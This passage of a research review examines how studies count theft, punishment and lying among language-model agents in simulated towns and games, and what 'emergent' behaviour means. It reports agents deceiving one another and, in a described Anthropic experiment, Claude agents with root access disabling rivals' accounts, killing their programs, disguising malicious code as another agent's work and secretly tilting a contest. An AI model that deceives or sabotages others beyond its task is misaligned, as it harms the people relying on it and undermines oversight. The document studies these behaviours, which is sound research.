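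The word "crime" can change meaning even within one study. Akkil and colleagues define crime as punches, thefts and arson, but Kade's three offences in the mixed town include an act of intimidation. They also give Flora's total as 28 fires in one part of the paper and 56 in another. The program might have logged each fire twice, but the paper doesn't explain the doubling. In CoordX World, most crimes were intimidation, so its totals can't be compared with Emergence World's, even after adjusting for time.

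### Telling punishment from aggression

When the program has no separate action for punishment, researchers have to decide which harmful acts count as punishment. It helps to know what the target did earlier, whether the agent gave up anything to harm it, and whether the agent gained from the harm. Cross and colleagues' experiment is a clear case of punishment, because the observer paid to fine a selfish player and received none of the fine.

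In an open world, these facts often support different classifications of the same act. To illustrate this, we can apply two reasonable rules to a made-up log of five events. Under the conduct rule, harming an agent is punishment if that agent had earlier robbed someone who had done nothing wrong. Under the cost rule, it is punishment if the agent doing the harm gave something up and took nothing.

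| Event | Conduct rule | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A takes 3 wood from B, who has harmed nobody | Theft | Theft |
| 2. B takes 3 wood from A | Punishment | Theft |
| 3. C, a bystander, takes 3 wood from A | Punishment | Theft |
| 4. D gives up 1 wood to destroy 3 of A's | Punishment | Punishment |
| 5. A gives up 1 wood to destroy 3 of D's | Aggression | Punishment |
| Share of events that are punishment | 60% | 40% |
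| Number of thefts | 1 | 3 |

The two rules classify only two of the five events the same way. If punishment had to meet both conditions, only event 4 would count, or 20% of the events. The cost rule counts A's retaliation as punishment, while the conduct rule counts C's taking of the wood as punishment, even though C may simply have wanted it. Kade's thefts from the arsonist in Emergence World would also be classified differently, as punishment under a conduct rule that covered arson and as theft under the cost rule.

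The conduct rule is also unreliable in a town where nearly everyone has robbed somebody, because it would classify nearly all violence as punishment, even if agents chose their victims at random. Comparing rates avoids this problem. Suppose agents harm known thieves in 10 of 50 meetings and everyone else in 30 of 150. The conduct rule would count the 10 acts against thieves as punishment, but agents harmed both groups 20% of the time, so there is no sign that they were punishing theft. Teo's targeting slope makes a similar comparison for public goods games, using contributions instead of past thefts.

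### One offender and a handful of runs

A town's crime rate may describe only one or two of its agents. A simple way to express this is the effective number of offenders,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each p is one agent's share of the crimes. If ten agents offend equally, the result is 10. In Emergence World's mixed town it is 2.4, because of Flora and Mira. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' second study, where Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes, it is 1.2. That study had 26 runs, but it mostly measured how one character profile responds to enforcement.

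How much agents differ from one another can also be informative. A punishment rate of 50% could mean that every agent punishes half the time, or that half of them always punish and the others never do, and those groups would probably develop differently. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a review of 21 studies, found that most check whether the average matches human behaviour and fewer check the variation. In the studies that check variation, language models usually vary less than people.

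Runs with identical settings also differ. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' second study, the five towns with certain proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. The average is 52, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of −12 to 116, which is so wide that it includes impossible negative counts. Treating the 260 crimes as independent events would wrongly narrow the interval to 46 to 58. Only the runs are independent, because within a run one fight leads to another and the same agent starts most of them.

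With this much variation, researchers would need more than 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rule had halved crime. One two-day run in the third study used up its $10 budget at hour 43, so about 125 three-day runs might cost only around $2,000. Emergence World's 15-day towns, which have three times as many tools, would cost far more to repeat. Akkil and colleagues published figures for only one "representative" run of each town and make no statistical claims about which model is worse.

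Some recent studies of other social behaviour use more runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical settings and reports the variation between them as a result. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) describes a naming game in which each version was run 20 times. In the basic version, 7 of the 20 groups settled on a particular name. The 95% interval for that share is 18% to 57%, so even 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome.

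More runs can't correct for an unusual prompt. When Downes and colleagues addressed each agent as a player instead of an outside observer, all 20 groups chose the same name. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the same personality description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Across 30 runs per format, changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by about 1 point. Ye and colleagues argue that a study meant to guide policy needs more of these checks than one meant to suggest hypotheses. By that standard, a theft rate from a single prompt can suggest hypotheses but can't guide policy, even after many runs.

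### When a language model does the counting

Agents have no separate tool for lying, so lies can't be counted from the program's log as thefts can. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in batches of 50. They then checked every accusation of deception against the records of credits, votes and actions.

| Town | Accusations | Confirmed | Wrong | Could not be checked | Announced experiments |
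|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 81 accusations, 39 matched the records. In the 11 "experiments," Claude agents had agreed to spread false claims to see how others reacted. Whether those cases count as deception depends on the definition.

A single lie can also produce several confirmed cases. An agent that told five neighbours it had no credits received five labels, and all 29 accusations in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town's higher count of confirmed cases, 18 compared with 12 in the mixed town, might therefore reflect how many neighbours its agents asked for help.

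Checking the model's accusations reveals false alarms but not the lies it missed. The model saw no more than 300 characters of detail for each action, and when a batch failed, the software marked all 50 actions in it as innocent. It marked up to 200 actions this way in each of the Claude and Grok towns. To estimate how many lies the model missed, the researchers would also have to check a random sample of the actions it cleared.

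The same model labelled violence, theft and arson, which the researchers could compare with the program's log. The model caught every punch, theft and fire, but it also counted failed attempts, and diary entries and memories about earlier crimes. Its totals, which include deception, were 1,018 for Gemini, 414 for Grok and 23 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 683, 183 and 2 completed crimes. With these labels, the Grok town would have at least 10.4 violations per agent-day if it lasted four days, and the Gemini town 6.8. Akkil and colleagues sensibly used the log for crimes and the model only for deception.

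Motives are harder to label than lies. A record of credits can prove that an agent lied about having no money, but it can't prove that the agent threw a punch out of revenge, and neither can any other record. Even if two language models label the motive the same way, both could be repeating the agent's own explanation. Researchers can learn more by testing what the motive predicts. For revenge, they could compare how often agents were attacked before and after they reported crimes.

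### The figures a study should report

The table lists the minimum a study would need to publish for others to compare its rates, and what the Emergence World announcement and paper provide for the Grok town.

| Figure | Available for the Grok town |
|---|---|
| Attempts and completed acts, for each kind of act | 183 completed crimes, not broken down by kind |
| Agent-days and total actions | Neither, only the approximate date of extinction and crimes as a share of actions |
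| Opportunities for each kind of act | None |
| Acts by each agent | One agent's rate (Kade, 3.6% of actions) |
| Number of runs and the totals for each | One run out of "several" |
| The rule that separates punishment from aggression | None, since all violence counts as crime |
| Labels checked, with the number right, wrong and uncheckable | 8 checked: 4 right, 4 wrong |
| Cleared actions checked for missed cases | None for deception |

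Akkil and colleagues released the logs of the runs they describe, so other researchers could calculate many of the missing figures for this one Grok town. They would still need the logs of the unpublished runs to find out how typical the town was.

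## In what sense the behaviour is emergent

Researchers often call theft and punishment among language-model agents "emergent", a word with at least three meanings. In the loosest sense, behaviour is emergent if nobody instructed the agents to do it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, where they describe behaviour such as organising a Valentine's Day party or deceiving other agents in games as "not pre-programmed".

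A stricter meaning is that the behaviour appears in a group but not in any of its members alone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend a finding of this kind in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. In their naming game, agents in a population are paired, and both score points if they choose the same name. The populations settled on a shared name, and they favoured certain names even when agents tested alone had no preference.

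The third meaning is that nobody could predict the outcome from the rules without running the simulation.

A behaviour can be emergent in one sense but not in another. Nobody tells GovSim's five fishers to empty the lake, and one fisher taking 12 tons a month couldn't empty it alone, but simple arithmetic predicts that five fishers taking that much will. In Cross and colleagues' experiment, a GPT-4o agent gave up some of its own payoff to punish a programmed player without being instructed to, but it was the only language model in the game. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues told their agents to punish, but chance probably decided which of two punishing strategies became more common.

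Predictability can also depend on the size of the group. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a follow-up to the naming game in which simulated agents chose words with probabilities taken from language models. Small populations settled on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

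### The argument for emergence

The case that theft and punishment emerge from interaction can be set out in four steps:

1. Nobody told the agents to steal or punish.
2. They did so regularly.
3. The menu of actions, the assigned roles and recall of known games do not explain it.
4. So it arises from the agents' interaction.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because training may have made a model ready to steal or punish regardless of who its partner is. The behaviour would then be emergent only in the loosest sense.

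### What the agents were told

Some prompts come close to ordering the behaviour. Dai and colleagues told hungry agents that they must rob, and Anchor, the agent behind most of the crime in CoordX World, had a profile that called for conflict. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit updated in 2026 to cover 576 simulations, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. The audit accepts some assigned personalities. For example, making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of public goods games, but not a study of how selfish agents play them.

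Other prompts state only a goal. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to "maximize the number of units" they finished with. In a game where stealing gains an agent units, that goal would make theft an obvious means even without an order to steal, much as reward made aggression worth learning for reinforcement-learning agents. The goal gives agents less reason to give up units to punish others. No two agents met more than once, so a punisher had little prospect of recovering those units, and the goal doesn't readily explain why the Gemini agents punished so often.

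Masumori and Ikegami come closest to satisfying the first premise. They give the agents no goal in the prompt, although they do warn that an agent without energy dies and list killing a neighbour among the possible actions.

Only certain models did these things regularly, and only in certain settings. Most of the models in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials never attacked. GPT-4o usually did, but it hardly punished anyone in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game.

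### The names of the actions

An agent given a list of actions that includes "steal" doesn't have to come up with the idea of stealing. The action's name may also affect how often the agent chooses it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, using a 50-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. They changed the description of the game in steps, but defecting always had the higher payoff in any single round. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

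| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Cooperate" and "Defect" renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions had their usual names, but about half the time or less when the names changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action Llama-3-8B favoured at each of its 32 layers. With the usual names, the probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end, then fell to 39% at the last layer. With neutral names, the late rise disappeared.

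This evidence complicates the objection that a menu encourages theft by naming it. The label "defect" seems to have discouraged the larger models from defecting, so "steal" might also discourage stealing, and a neutral name could produce more theft. However, these are older models, and the larger ones cooperated this reliably only when they answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned step by step, they mostly defected even with the usual names.

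Letters are not neutral names either. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for two actions, and selected pairs that made an opponent initially cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a bias towards the letter A that persisted when A was no longer listed first. A fair test of the word "steal" would therefore need several replacement names, assigned at random.

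### Recall of known games

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised the possibility that agents in the original naming-game study were recalling their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each what the setup reminded it of, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that observers can't distinguish agents that develop a convention from agents that reproduce what they have read about conventions.

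Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that an agent can't use recall to decide which name to choose, because all the names earn the same reward. To each model, the game also appeared to involve only one partner, and if each pair had stuck with its first successful name, the population would not have agreed on one. Small groups of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the others were following a remembered script.

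These replies work less well for punishment. The theoretical answer to a public goods game, to contribute nothing, is well known, and so is the finding that many people pay to punish free riders. Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves concede that recall may spoil tests with the ultimatum game, which also has a famous human result. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing.

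Current models recognise many of these experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its purpose. They were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot. At least half of the six recognised 89.5% of the public goods and common-pool designs, but only 12.5% of the open-ended agent societies. Recall is therefore a more serious problem for research on punishment in public goods games than for research on theft in simulated towns. However, the paper names Masumori and Ikegami's gridworld as a recognisable version of Sugarscape.

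Recognising a game doesn't prove that a model bases its choices on what it remembers. If agents were copying the human results, they should have punished free riders and then contributed more. Teo's agents contributed less when punishment was possible, and several of the models punished generous players most. But textbooks cover theories that predict selfish play as well as examples of generous behaviour, so recall could explain almost any result. That makes the explanation hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance what the model should have remembered.

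The agents' reasoning gives some support to this view. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, 83% of the coded explanations from agents that had received neutral lessons were generic or resembled role-play. One agent with no lessons gave half its tokens in the first round to "encourage others to contribute", but it had no history to respond to yet and could hardly have offered anything but a general reason.

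### Differences between models and mixed groups

Different models given the same prompt often behave differently, which they should not do if the listed actions or the literature in their training data determined their behaviour. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this argument about prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which models showed distinct strategic "fingerprints" although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. The differences between GPT-4o and the Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's trials also support the argument.

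The difference between models under identical conditions shows that the prompt alone doesn't explain their behaviour, but it doesn't show that interaction is responsible. The first explanation to consider is their training, which could also explain why two models that have read the same book apply it differently.

Mixed groups give better evidence of interaction, because the model stays the same while its partners change. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected in the named prisoner's dilemma, with each of the larger models. The larger models had always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another, but in these pairs both sides defected in almost every round. Kade, the Claude agent that robbed an arsonist in Emergence World's mixed town, may be a similar case.

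A programmed opponent that always defected might have had the same effect on the larger models. In that case, the shift would be a fixed tendency to answer defection with defection, which a researcher could find by testing one model at a time.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for the effect of reformatting an agent's personality description in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reformatting shifted cooperation by 75.2 percentage points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, but by only 27.1 points on average when one GPT-5.2 agent played against four scripted opponents. Interaction also magnified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

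So a model's behaviour can change much more through interaction than it does when the model acts alone. It is less clear whether the partner has to be another language model. Three of the four scripted opponents (one always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random) did not respond to the agent's moves. Only the fourth, which copied the agent's previous move, could start a run of mutual cooperation or defection. Comparing the results with those for that opponent alone would show more precisely what a second language model adds.

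### Who supplies the stakes

*In Search of Machine Normativity*, by Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge, focuses less on whether agents interact than on why anything in the game matters to them. It calls something a stake if an agent changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. Its criticism of prompts that tell agents what to care about applies to most experiments in the field, because the experimenter supplies the world, the payoffs and usually the goal.

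They distinguish between stakes that exist only in the prompt, such as points to maximise, and "emulated" stakes that a model acquires in training. One of their examples is a study in which a model often abandoned its correct answer after seeing scripted participants all give the same wrong one, although the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. In another study they cite, five of six models conformed more when social pressure was higher, for example when the vote was public.

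Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm:

- Does behaviour become more uniform across the group?
- Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer reward or punish one another? (A pattern that persists can still count if the group enforced it earlier.)
- Do similar groups settle on different patterns?

The behaviour in the naming game counts as emergent, at least in small populations. In Teo's public goods game, agents contributed more when nobody could punish them, so their contributions show no sign of a norm maintained by punishment.

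The criticism applies to many human experiments too, as Anagnou and Salge acknowledge, because economists also tell people what they can earn. They answer that we already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. Supplying a payoff also doesn't determine everything that happens in a game. For example, Horiguchi and colleagues told their agents how vengeful to be, but didn't tell them to punish those who punished cheaters.

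Anagnou and Salge interpret the killings in Masumori and Ikegami's gridworld as evidence that the models have something like a stake in survival, learned from text in which death is usually bad. But models trained on broadly similar text behaved very differently in the same gridworld, so any such stake must depend on more than a general association between death and harm. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing models before and after the later stages of training, which could show where the difference arises.

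Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, ask when a collection of agents counts as a society. They require that agents have their own objectives, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact over time in large numbers. They argue that no existing system fully meets all four conditions. When trading programs only carry out fixed strategies, for example, any resulting pattern is attributable to the firms that wrote them. By the same reasoning, punishment by agents that were told to be "moralists" is largely attributable to the researchers.

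The requirement for large numbers of agents is less useful here, because Lee and colleagues give no minimum and theft needs only two. Two agents may be too few for a society, but they are enough to test whether one robs the other only because of how the other behaves.

### Claude agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict outside these games. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model their own virtual machines and asked each copy to rewrite the same server software, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. They worked for four hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

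The agents could run ordinary commands on the shared machine, rather than choosing from a list of hostile actions. At least one had administrator ("root") access, according to its own quoted reasoning. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

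The outcome depended on the model. In 98% of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed on a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Some agents apologised and removed their malicious code. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which programming language to use, although the agent working in Rust privately looked for criteria that would favour Rust.

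Little of this is theft as defined here, because an agent that locks a rival out of the rival's account doesn't gain the account. It isn't clearly punishment either, because an agent that shuts down a rival's program may be retaliating or may only be removing an obstacle to its own.

The experiment is still a useful test of the argument for emergence. By Anthropic's account, the agents were asked to translate software and were never ordered to sabotage anyone. Sabotage wasn't offered as an option, and the situation isn't a textbook game. But the researchers created the conflict by assigning three tasks that could not all succeed. The full prompts, which Anthropic doesn't publish, might also have affected how far the agents went. The tasks made some conflict predictable, but not whether it would end in a lockout or a truce, since the same tasks led to different endings with different models.

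### Experiments that would decide

Four changes to the usual experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers have tried each of them, but seldom on theft or punishment.

| Change | What it tests | Closest experiments so far |
|---|---|---|
| Give actions neutral names | Whether the word itself affects the choice | Teo, for punishment; Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, for cooperation |
| Use neutral roles | Whether the profile causes the conflict | Chen, for favouritism between groups |
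| Use unfamiliar payoffs | Whether agents rely on known games | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, for two-player games |
| Replace the partners with scripts | Whether the behaviour needs other language models | Cross and colleagues, for punishment; Ye and colleagues, for cooperation |

Agents changed how much they contributed when Teo renamed punishment. Nobody appears to have tried renaming "steal". An experimenter could give the action an arbitrary name in a gridworld and describe it only as moving one unit from a neighbour to the agent. If agents took just as much, the word "steal" would not explain their behaviour, although the experimenter would still have given them the option to take.

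Chen (2026) tested neutral roles in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* by sorting agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and having them divide points for ten rounds. The names alone had a large effect when agents could not keep the points, typically about 6 points out of 10, but this fell to about 2 once they could. What agents had seen their group do then mattered more. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also reports that factions formed when the labels were only colours. CoordX World would be a good place to test whether neutral roles also lead to crime, by giving Anchor a profile that doesn't call for conflict.

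Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. Favouritism nearly vanished when the invented record showed groups treating everyone equally, and reversed when it showed an agent's own group favouring the other side. GPT-6 Astra divided points equally in 590 of 592 replies after real play, but responded strongly to an invented record of groups favouring their own members. The model was therefore already disposed to take sides, but its own interactions had not brought this out.

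Recalling known games is less useful to a model when the payoffs are unfamiliar. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral action names. In the six that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, although they had always cooperated in the named prisoner's dilemma. A similar test of punishment could vary how much payoff the punisher gives up and how much the target loses, without calling the game a public goods game. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known game is enough, because a model may still recognise its structure.

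Tests with scripted partners are especially important when all the agents are copies of one model, because copies can behave alike without influencing each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) shows how an apparent group effect can fail such a test. In a simulation, agents that handled images seemed to push one another towards more uneven answers. The effect disappeared when Liu switched off the only code that treated images differently. With that code on, the effect also appeared in agents that could not communicate.

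Cross and colleagues' scripted offender shows that punishment doesn't require a group of language models. To test whether the same is true of theft, a researcher could put one agent next to a neighbour that does nothing, one that copies its last action, or one that replays moves recorded from an earlier game. If the agent robbed the passive neighbour as often as it robbed another language model, interaction would not be needed to explain the theft. Anthropic doesn't report an equivalent test for its experiment, in which one Claude agent would face a simple program that kept restoring the old software.
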